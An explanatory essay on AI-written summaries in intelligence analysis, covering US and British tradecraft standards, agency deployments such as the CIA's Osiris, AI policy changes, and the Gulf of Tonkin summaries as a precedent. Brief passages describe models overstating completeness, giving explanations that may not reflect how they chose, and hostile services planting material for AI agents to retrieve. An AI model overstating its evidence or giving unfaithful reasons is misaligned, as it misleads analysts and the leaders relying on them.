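# AI-Generated Summaries in Intelligence Analysis and the Erosion of Analytic Tradecraft

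## What standards govern intelligence analysis, and what is a machine summary?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments that a government can act on. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes it as a form of delegation in which leaders rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them, because no policymaker can sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites in person. Raw reporting is the material as collected, such as an agent's report, an intercepted call, a satellite image or a news item. Finished intelligence is an assessment that analysts write from raw reporting and send to decision-makers. Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods and standards analysts use to weigh sources, test explanations and state how unsure they are.

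Analysts now also work with machine summaries, in which a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, condenses several documents for a reader who may not open them. Whether the analyst opens them matters most, because a summary read alongside the originals only saves some time, but an analyst who reads it in their place depends on it as evidence.

### From a raw report to a leader's briefing

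McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) on a fellowship at Harvard. The paper gives a simple invented case in which a surveillance team is watching someone suspected of espionage. The team reports that the suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. At this stage the service has no explanation for these manoeuvres.

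The report joins a queue, and triage determines who reads it. In 1960 Joseph Becker, a pioneer of information technology, described automating this step with computers that would match incoming cables against a "profile" of words for each analyst. Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, revisits Becker's article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026). A language model can also put a one-line digest above each report. A digest that reads "suspect drove evasively" already contains an interpretation, and an analyst who spends ten seconds deciding whether to open the report sees that interpretation but not the red lights in the report.

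The analyst then writes a judgment, using the report and whatever else the service holds on the suspect, perhaps intercepts, travel records and older assessments. A model can condense this material or write the first draft. Malphurs tried a leading model as a drafting aid for the article on Becker and found it fast and useful for comparing texts, but it tended to make everything sound slightly more complete than it was. This is one writer's experience with one essay, but the same tendency would do real damage in an assessment, because the gaps are often what the reader most needs to know about.

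Supervisors then review the draft, and they may also rely on a model's account of the evidence behind it. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, writing in the same CIA journal, points out that reviewers must now judge the credibility of partly machine-generated text, and that existing tradecraft includes no method for auditing the machine-generated parts.

Coordination follows review or overlaps with it. The drafting agency circulates the text to other agencies with a stake in the subject, which accept it, ask for changes or record a different view. If one agency thinks the suspect was trying to expose anyone following and another thinks the suspect was drunk, a model can merge their comments into a single clean text. That text may keep the disagreement or reduce it to a phrase like "erratic driving of possible concern".

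The chain ends with the briefing. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence controls the president's daily intelligence briefings (The Washington Times, 2026). A machine summary at this stage condenses finished products that may already rest on condensed reports. A cabinet member could therefore hear that the suspect "practises counter-surveillance" from a briefer who has never read about the three manoeuvres behind that claim.

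People also lose information when they condense material at each of these stages. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security news site, argues that finished documents already leave out the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It says well-designed AI tools could help by recording each step in a searchable log. The proposal is attractive, but a log would protect readers only if someone checked it.

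### Directive 203

The American rules grew out of the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, as McMahon recounts, a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress then wrote a duty of analytic integrity into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out that duty in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced the directive's text in 2015.

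The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. It must also follow nine tradecraft standards, which hold most of the practical detail. Under these, analysts should:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deliberate deception. (A companion rule, Directive 206, covers citations.)
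2. Express and explain uncertainty, both about the event and about the basis for the judgment.
3. Keep underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments, and explain what happens to the judgment if an assumption proves wrong.
4. Analyse alternatives: identify plausible rival hypotheses, assess them, and name the signs that would make them more or less likely.
5. Address what the customer needs to know and what the analysis implies.
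6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front and significant contrary information acknowledged.
7. Explain how a judgment changes or continues earlier ones, and bring significant differences between agencies to the customer's attention.
8. Make accurate judgments, without dodging hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The suspect's drive illustrates the distinctions the third standard requires. The red lights are information, the idea that trained spies drive this way to expose followers is an assumption, and the conclusion that the suspect was probably checking for surveillance is a judgment. The phrase "drove evasively" combines all three without distinguishing them.

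McMahon sets out what an AI tool would have to do to keep them apart. It would have to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark exact wording as quotation, and report facts without loaded terms. If it characterised the driving, it would have to cite a source on what counter-surveillance looks like. Its findings would have to change if a later report established that somebody else was driving. To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would also have to offer a plausible rival explanation, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it was less persuasive than the main judgment. McMahon thinks tools may well be able to do all this, but presents these as conditions, not as findings about any product.

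Enforcement relies on reviews and complaints. Each agency evaluates its own products against the standards, and ODNI periodically reviews products from all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. An analyst who suspects bias, politicisation or poor tradecraft can raise it with a designated person or office in the agency. If those procedures fail, or would not keep the complaint confidential, the analyst can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, an independent senior official who can counsel, arbitrate and open inquiries. The ombuds is therefore a dissent channel, meaning a formal way to record disagreement so that it reaches a reader or reviewer.

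The standards appear not to have been revised in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief still described the directive as nine tradecraft standards in eight pages. A technical amendment in 2022 strengthened the ombuds's independence, and a later one requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. Officials have put their AI policy in other documents. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list, includes a separate Directive 505 on artificial intelligence from January 2025, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes further standards in preparation.

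Directive 203 has no explicit language on the role of technology, as McMahon notes, so it applies to machine summaries only by implication. The duty to describe "methodologies" is broad enough to cover disclosure that a model helped write a product. But analysts can disclose only what they know about, and software may have sorted or condensed the material before it reached them without their knowledge.

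### The British standards and the two probability scales

Britain's counterpart is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, its parent body, the post dates from 2005 and its holder heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. PHIA's common analytical standards, published in March 2025, call for assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely (PHIA, 2025).

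Most of this overlaps with Directive 203, but the British text has stricter record-keeping standards. Analysts should keep a fully referenced copy of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence supporting each judgment and the evidence that contradicts it. They should also record how they evaluated differing hypotheses, in a form that others can find. An auditor could then check whether anyone tested a rival explanation, even if the published text reads smoothly.

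The United States and the United Kingdom both fix the meaning of probability words. American analysts must use one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. The British scale comes from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms (either set) | US band | British term | British band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
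| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

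The American and British scales do not match exactly. "Unlikely" can mean 40% on the American scale but not on the British one, and "realistic possibility" has no American equivalent. A summary that draws on reports from both countries has to make clear which scale each term comes from. Ordinary substitutes such as "may" or "could" belong to neither scale, and PHIA warns analysts against wording that implies a judgment without making clear what it is.

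The likelihood of an event is separate from an analyst's confidence, which depends on how solid the basis for the estimate is. An analyst who thinks an attack very likely based on a single untested source should report low confidence. British analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Summarising often means combining two sentences, so a summary can break this rule even if it keeps every word of the original judgment.

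Analysts may rarely follow the scale. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* says that only a tiny percentage of assessments used the directive's probability framework. That figure is the recollection of one writer who has worked on many assessments, but it is a reason not to judge machine summaries against an ideal that human analysts never reached.

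### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to enormous amounts of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every fragment (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After the initial fitting, developers train the model further to favour answers that people or automated checks rate as accurate and useful. To get a summary, software gives the model the reports and an instruction, such as "condense these twelve reports into 200 words for a minister". The software uses the model's probabilities to select a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the summary is complete.

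The input reports influence every step, usually strongly. But the basic procedure does not link sentences in the summary to sentences in the reports, or separately check them against each other. Developers can add these links and checks. Without them, the summary may contain a fluent sentence that the reports do not support, which is a fabrication, often called a hallucination.

Older summarising software mostly worked by extraction. It scored each sentence in a document for importance, for example by how often its main words recurred, and copied out the highest-scoring ones. An extract can mislead by leaving things out or taking a sentence out of context, but every sentence comes from the source, where a reader can search for it. Language models normally write new sentences, which researchers call abstractive summarisation. This lets them merge twelve reports in four languages into one readable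 paragraph, but it also means they can describe three traffic violations as evasive driving. Some tools combine the methods by having the model quote key passages within its own prose.

An intelligence service's archives are far too large to fit into a model's input, so many tools search the archives before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes from those passages, often with a reference beside each claim.

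The search and the writing can fail independently. If the search misses the one report that contradicts the others, the summary can accurately reflect every passage the model received and still be misleading. Newer tools reduce this risk by letting a model run several searches and read whole documents, but the analyst still cannot tell from the summary what the searches missed.

### What erosion would look like

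Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. If so, a count of wrong predictions would pick up the problem late. Weak methods can yield correct answers for years, particularly on quiet subjects. Erosion of tradecraft therefore has to mean something that an inspector could observe in the work itself:

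- Claims lack a source trail. An inspector picks statements from an assessment, tries to follow each one back to the raw report it rests on, and cannot.
- Analysts do not test alternatives. The subject is uncertain, but neither the product nor the file behind it contains a serious comparison with a rival explanation.
- Dissent disappears. Analysts or agencies disagreed during drafting or coordination, and the reader has no way to know.
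- Analysts become less able to do the work unaided. With the raw reports in front of them and no tool, they judge sources and build arguments worse than they used to, or worse than comparable colleagues who worked without one.

Each sign requires a comparison over time, because a lack of dissent suggests erosion only if the service used to show dissent. ODNI's reviews are an obvious place to look for a change, since they rate products against the same standards from year to year. Machines might raise the score on some measures. A model with the right instructions could use the official probability words every time, which would be an improvement if The Cipher Brief's contributor is right about current habits.

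Missing sources, untested alternatives and dropped disagreements can all be traced in the files, but loss of skill cannot. Pfaff worries about junior analysts, who learn judgment through back-and-forth with mentors and may have fewer of those exchanges when a model supplies the draft. Their products could look as good as ever even if they were learning less, so to detect the loss a service would have to take the tool away for a while and see how well they worked without it.

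## What are intelligence services using AI to write, and under which rules?

How far tradecraft could have eroded depends on how much work the intelligence services have already given to language models. US officials have publicly described using AI to summarize open sources, make imagery products that no person edits, and generate at least one entire report. Their plans go much further. In June 2026, the White House replaced the main policy on AI in national security.

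### What is already in use

The best-known tool is the CIA's Osiris, which handles open-source intelligence, or intelligence from public and commercially available material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, Osiris uses language models to combine large volumes of this material into summaries for analysts, and it includes a chatbot. Analysts can ask the chatbot about a line they doubt, which they can't do with a fixed summary. The chatbot helps less with omissions, because analysts are unlikely to ask about a report that the summary didn't hint at.

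Open sources were a sensible place to start because the material is plentiful and unclassified, and a sceptical analyst can usually look it up again. The Cipher Brief adds that satellite imagery and intercepted signals also suit AI, because they are rich in data and easy to measure. An agent's report is harder for AI to summarise because there may be only one, and its value depends on the agent's access and motives, about which the model may have no information.

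The CIA has also built a central platform for deploying models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025), an account of a talk by the agency's AI chief.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, has gone furthest in removing people from production. By June 2025 it was circulating AI-generated products so routinely that it had created a standard label for them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, wanted commanders and the president to know that a product "has not been touched by human hands". Whitworth calls these products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*.

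The CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that it had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* describes the report in roughly those terms, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. If an analyst chose the question, selected the material and approved the draft, the model did roughly what a junior analyst does. If nobody did any of this, the report skipped the stages at which a person might have caught a mistake. Neither outlet gives the report's subject, its readers or any assessment of its quality. Semafor also suggests that it may have been the first report of its kind, but NGA was already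 labelling products untouched by humans in mid-2025, so the claim holds at most for written reports.

The figure of 300 projects also doesn't show how much finished intelligence AI writes, because the projects could involve anything from translation to logistics.

There is less public information about other countries. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. That same year, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of how officials should present "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior decision-makers. The term covers insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning or language models. The study drew on seven months of research across British assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. It shows that people in government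 were already thinking about the problem, but it is weak evidence about which tools they had.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that managers of analysts in Australia and the United States had banned generative AI or severely limited it. Where they allowed it, they kept it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, produced the paper with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Canberra and Washington.

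Those managers evidently saw summarising as the safe use. It was the task the models of 2023 did best, and it seems modest compared with drafting an assessment. But a supervisor reviews a draft assessment before release, whereas a summary an analyst reads at their desk may get no review, even though it can influence everything the analyst writes afterwards.

### What officials have announced

Ellis's plans for the CIA centre on AI "coworkers" that would triage incoming material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and help draft key judgments, the short list of main conclusions at the start of a US assessment. Semafor reports that Ellis expects them to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One, Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous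 mission partner".

Ellis also promised that the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. That promise is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments, because choosing which four or five conclusions go at the top, and how firmly to state each one, is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who edits a proposed list starts from the model's choice of what is important. In *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), Pfaff describes how the analyst's role changes as a result, from being the only person making sense of the evidence to judging the machine's interpretation of it. Pfaff warns that an analyst under time pressure may simply accept that interpretation.

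In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised that the agency would take "smart risks" and make corrections along the way, because no approach to new technology is free of risk, according to the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He also said that only people can decide which path to follow. Most of the detail concerned purchasing. The agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to complete the security assessment. It now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months, and has made nearly 400 in half a year.

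Faster purchasing helps accuracy somewhat, because under the old timetable an analyst could have received a model two or three years out of date, with errors that developers had since reduced. But "course correct as we go" depends on someone noticing the mistakes. A failed software installation is obvious on the first day, whereas people may never notice that a summary left out a contradicting report.

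Ellis also wants the CIA to buy from several companies so that no single supplier can restrict its work. That position followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic declined to lift limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the president ordered agencies to phase out the company's products. A service that switches models has to repeat its tests, because results for one model may not hold for its replacement.

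Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon opened the way for wider use of AI in selecting battle targets. Under the revised principles, AI could initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people currently take the first step. Target selection differs from analysis and has more immediate consequences, but the people monitoring the AI depend on intelligence to know whether it is right.

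### The case for adoption

The argument for machine summaries starts from the fact that a large service collects more than its analysts can read, some of it in languages they do not speak. For much of this material, the realistic alternative to a machine summary is no reading at all, so the summaries should not be judged against a careful analyst's reading. If one report in ten thousand mentions that an army unit has moved its fuel stocks to a border, even a summariser that makes mistakes might bring that report to an analyst's attention.

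Human analysts also have weaknesses that a model might offset. SCSP points out that people who collate evidence by hand are liable to miss the item that contradicts their main argument, and can become attached to their existing positions. A model can take in far more text at once, and it has no reputation tied to last year's assessment. It could also help with demanding methods that many analysts skip because they take time. One of these is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst scores each item of evidence against every rival explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. If a tool could set up this comparison in minutes, more intelligence products might include one.

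Speed is the benefit officials mention most. In *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thinks AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. SCSP also lists translation, building databases, classification checks and parts of editorial review, where several layers of managers may read the same text.

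There is also a competitive argument for using the tools. An earlier opinion article in The Cipher Brief warned that the intelligence agencies supply a rapidly shrinking share of the information that decision-makers receive. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further and argues that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. If a minister can get an instant answer from a commercial chatbot, a rigorous assessment that arrives three days later may have no effect on the decision. On this view, refusing the tools would also erode tradecraft, by making it irrelevant.

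Some advocates want to reorganise intelligence work around AI. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes teams of human experts and AI systems that form to handle urgent or complex problems and refine their strategy as new intelligence arrives.

NGA reports on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven programme has models that meet or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects in imagery. This is important evidence that machines can take over a task analysts used to do, but it applies poorly to written summaries. Testers can count errors in object detection because a vehicle is either in the picture or not, while two competent analysts may disagree about whether a 200-word summary of twelve reports represents them fairly.

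The practitioners in SCSP's workshops had a different reservation, that a filter can be too precise. Analysts build expertise partly by reading reports that turn out to be only loosely relevant, because they learn the background of a subject and notice connections nobody asked about. A tool that removes those reports saves time but may leave analysts less knowledgeable in the long run.

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's journal, raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that any question worth an analyst's time is uncertain by nature, with evidence that is incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory, and that generative AI is badly suited to such questions. The article also relied on models' trouble with plain facts, but developers have since reduced that problem considerably, which weakens this part of the case. The argument about uncertainty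 has held up better, because more capable models do not fill gaps in the evidence, and a fluent paragraph can hide them. But human analysts face the same gaps, so the objection is a better reason to state uncertainty carefully than to keep models out.

SCSP acknowledges that a service faces a difficult choice when a model finds a pattern that no person can check by other means. It must either act on analysis it cannot verify or risk missing something real. The report suggests treating the AI as a source. Handlers judge a human agent partly by past performance, and a service could judge a model the same way, while people check a random selection of its inputs and look for corroboration elsewhere. This would work better for a stable model than for one the vendor replaces every few months, because each new version starts with a shorter record.

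### How good is the evidence of gains?

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named fabrication as a concern, but only one had measured it from start to finish in a system built for open-source intelligence. That system retrieved documents before writing and had a fabrication rate of 4%, under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

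The effect of a 4% rate on readers would depend on whether it counts sentences or summaries. If one sentence in 25 is unsupported, a typical two-page summary contains at least one. But most readers will go weeks without seeing a fabrication if only one summary in 25 contains one, and they may stop looking.

The review also shows how much the choice of test affects the result. In one benchmark, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. Another benchmark tested models on a threat analyst's daily work of sorting a stream of reports, searching for context, and writing up the findings. No model described complex attackers or wrote finished reports to a standard that analysts would accept. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably do better on both tests, but the choice of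 test still matters because analysts' daily work does not consist of multiple-choice questions.

Decision-making has received even less study. Palmieri and colleagues found plenty of research on collecting and analysing information, but far less on verifying it, reporting it, sharing it or supporting decisions. So there is little evidence that leaders decide better or worse when AI has prepared their reading. They also found that studies of AI agents tested them only in benign conditions. This is a serious gap for intelligence work, where hostile services have good reason to plant false or misleading material for AI agents to retrieve.

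The reviewers favour having models help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would depart from that division by drafting key judgments. The plan may still be sound, because the reviewers chose their studies partly by expert selection and the CIA may have test results that outsiders have never seen. But the public evidence does not yet support it.

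### Rules for AI-written intelligence

Until 2026 the most specific American rule came from the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued in October 2024 alongside National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The framework allowed agencies to circulate reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" only if they included sufficient warnings for readers to recognise this.

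A second clause of the framework presumed a use to be "high-impact" if AI was the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence. Before such use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, it also had to have people who had not developed the system evaluate it. It had to train the operators and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time.

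Both clauses covered only work done entirely by AI, so an analyst who rewrote a few sentences of a machine's draft could argue that neither applied. Neither clause covered a summary that an analyst read before writing. Such a summary would have counted as high-impact under the framework's general definition only if someone recognised that it had become a principal basis for a risky decision.

The framework has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the earlier administration wrote the framework to carry out a section of Memorandum 25, so it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would cover.

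The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to give staff the most advanced models without delay. Its public text does not require agencies to warn readers about AI-written analysis. It orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by early September 2026 and standard methods for testing AI by early October. It also calls for a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations, and for a classified annex. A replacement for the warning clause could appear in the new policy, or in the annex, where the public would not see it.

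In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. The criticism is fair on the narrow question of labels, because a concrete rule disappeared before its replacement was ready. The memorandum still holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires testing, though how much that protects readers will depend on what the tests measure.

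Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' own policy on AI, probably remains in force. The intelligence director's office issued it in January 2025 and soon amended it to reflect new executive orders. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Memorandum 25, but its legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order, so it does not lapse with the memorandum. The directive still requires agencies to base their risk management on the 2024 framework, which no longer seems to exist. Further changes are likely because the new memorandum also requires agencies to align their existing policies with it.

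Several of the directive's provisions bear directly on machine summaries:

- Staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace what it produces.
- Agencies must inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Operational needs, security and the protection of sources can all override this duty.
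- Agencies must keep data traceable between a system's inputs and its outputs, as far as practicable.
- Where relevant, designers must build AI so that staff can meet the analytic standards in Directive 203 and the sourcing rules in Directive 206.
- Agencies must audit their AI periodically and list their models in a shared registry.

The notice requirement is broader than the lapsed clause, because "substantially influenced" can cover a document that a person wrote. But the phrase is hard to apply, and the directive does not define it. An analyst might read ten machine summaries, open two of the originals, and write an assessment without further help. The summaries may have determined which two reports the analyst opened, yet the analyst may believe that AI had no substantial influence on the result. The directive also exempts most use of free, unmodified public AI on ordinary public terms,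 so an analyst who consults a public chatbot for background may be outside most of these rules.

Congress has left the content of the rules largely to the executive. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 50 § 3334m*, the Director of National Intelligence must create rules for how the agencies buy, build, use and maintain AI, keep those rules up to date, and make them consistent with the ethics guidance of the Director's own office. A new president can therefore rewrite the policy but cannot lawfully abolish it without replacing it.

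### Can a machine meet Directive 203?

McMahon's 2024 paper is the closest thing to an assessment of AI against the tradecraft standards. It covers two of the nine: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analyzing alternatives. McMahon chose these two because they are simple to test with a sample set of documents, and recommends such an experiment but reports no results from one. The paper also omits some requirements of these two standards, such as naming the signs that would change a judgment. The other seven standards, including accuracy and the description of sources, still need the same kind of assessment.

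Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and some of McMahon's conditions now look easy to meet.

| Condition for the tool | Position with current models |
|---|---|
| Cite documents the analyst can open | Many tools do this; someone still has to check that the document supports the claim |
| Mark exact wording as quotation | Largely solved, and software can check quotations against the original |
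| Report facts without characterising them | Models can follow this instruction, but an ordinary request for a summary does not include it |
| Revise findings when a new report undermines them | Models can do this once they receive the report; copies already sent to readers stay as they were |
| Keep to the required format | No longer a serious obstacle |
| Offer a plausible alternative and explain its weakness | Models can write one; whether it is a serious rival takes expert judgment |

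SCSP's description of models as weak at logical deduction and mathematics is also out of date. But improvements in newer models don't help an analyst whose agency still runs an old one. The June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff, which implies that the gap still existed.

One of McMahon's conditions has proved harder to meet. Drawing on principles from the US standards institute NIST, McMahon wants tools whose explanations correctly reflect how they reached an output. A model asked why it preferred one hypothesis will write a clear and sensible answer. But it generates that answer in the same way as any other text, so its stated reasons may differ from what produced the choice. An analyst can check whether those reasons are good much more easily than whether they led to the choice.

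McMahon's main proposal was therefore to add a paragraph to Directive 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This requirement is more demanding than a general statement that staff are accountable, because a supervisor can test it by asking an analyst to defend the assessment without the tool. McMahon also suggested a standing group to study AI's effect on the standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how analysts would use a tool in a crisis and another works out how it could contribute to a failure.

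The proposed paragraph deliberately covers only the analyst's assessments and judgments, not the large volume of data that software may have processed beforehand. Much machine summarising happens at that earlier stage, so an analyst could follow the paragraph and still base an assessment on summaries that nobody had checked.

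## How did condensed reports mislead leaders before AI?

Leaders relied on unchecked summaries long before language models existed. Three American intelligence failures, over the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, Iran in 1978 and Iraq in 2002, show in unusual detail how this went wrong, because researchers later went back to the original reporting. Each led to a post-mortem, an official or scholarly inquiry into why the judgment failed.

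### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack and fired at radar contacts. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases. His administration also used the incident to win Senate approval, with only two votes against, for a resolution that gave him legal cover to expand the war.

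The second attack never happened. Hanyok reconstructed the night from the National Security Agency's (NSA) own intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history the agency kept classified until 2005. North Vietnam's navy had been salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the American ships, reported within hours that he doubted many aspects of the attack. The sailors' accounts conflicted, so officials in Washington looked to the intercepts to determine whether it had happened.

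Hanyok identified 59 NSA products from 3 to 6 August, such as translations and reports on boat movements, that had some bearing on the supposed attack. NSA used only six of them in its official chronology, issued that October. Those six were the only ones that could suggest North Vietnam intended to attack, yet NSA described the selection as "representative" in the introduction. The omitted products included orders to stay away from the Americans and evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were. Hanyok found 122 relevant products for the whole episode, from 2 to 4 August, but NSA had based its official account on 15.

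The administration's main proof was a translation that reached Washington on the afternoon of 4 August, while officials were trying to resolve Herrick's doubts. They took it for a North Vietnamese report on the battle. Hanyok concluded that NSA had combined two separate messages. The first probably described the fighting on 2 August. In the second, North Vietnamese observers reported seeing aircraft fall into the sea, though they had probably seen American flares or shells. An intercept station in the Philippines had translated one phrase as the loss of two "comrades", which NSA changed to two boats. The translation also omitted the times when the message was sent and intercepted, which would have shown that the sender probably wrote it before or just as the destroyers opened fire.

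About six hours later NSA began quoting the translation in summary reports. The third summary claimed that intercepts proved "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had carried out a planned attack. Some of the supporting details had changed meaning along the way:

- The third summary contained the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy", apparently about a North Vietnamese squadron commander. The original message was an instruction about what a boat should do *when* it met the enemy, and the Americans intercepted it after the supposed battle.
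- A North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two single-propeller aircraft coming to investigate, presumably to look at the ship itself. In the first summary they became two bombers, apparently shadowing the destroyers some sixty miles away. They were probably American planes.

NSA's rules required source notes in summaries of this kind, but the writers left them out. Hanyok needed extensive research to find the originals, so an official reading the summary in August 1964 had little chance of spotting the changes. On 6 August, however, a Defense Intelligence Agency representative told NSA that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, found the third summary insufficient as evidence. NSA asked its field stations for more intercepts, but they had nothing to add.

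The October chronology came too late to affect the air strikes, but it did lasting damage as the official record. When Senate committees looked into the incident in 1968 and 1975, NSA gave them only material from the chronology. Many senators remained sceptical in 1968, but they had no access to the intercepts that would have proved them right.

Hanyok blames analytic errors for the first mistaken reports and selective reporting for what followed. He considers the summaries deliberately skewed, although he found neither a conspiracy nor good evidence of pressure from the administration. He thinks NSA staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever did not fit. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, objected in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack, so they mainly disagreed about how the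 staff had handled the evidence. Hanyok defended his original article in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The staff's motives matter for judging them, but a reader who saw only six of the 59 products would have been equally misled whether the selection was dishonest or sincere.

### Iran, 1978

The daily reports did cover most of the relevant events in Iran. Protests against the Shah, the country's American-backed monarch, grew during 1978, and he left the country in January 1979. On 11 November 1978, President Jimmy Carter wrote to three senior advisers to complain about the quality of the intelligence he was getting. According to *Policy Perception and Misperception*, the letter implied that intelligence was at fault, not policy.

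The CIA's analytic branch commissioned a post-mortem, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist working there as a consultant, wrote most of it. The 186-page study (National Security Archive, 2019) was titled *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* and examined the agency's work from mid-1977 to early November 1978 (Devlin and Jervis, 1979).

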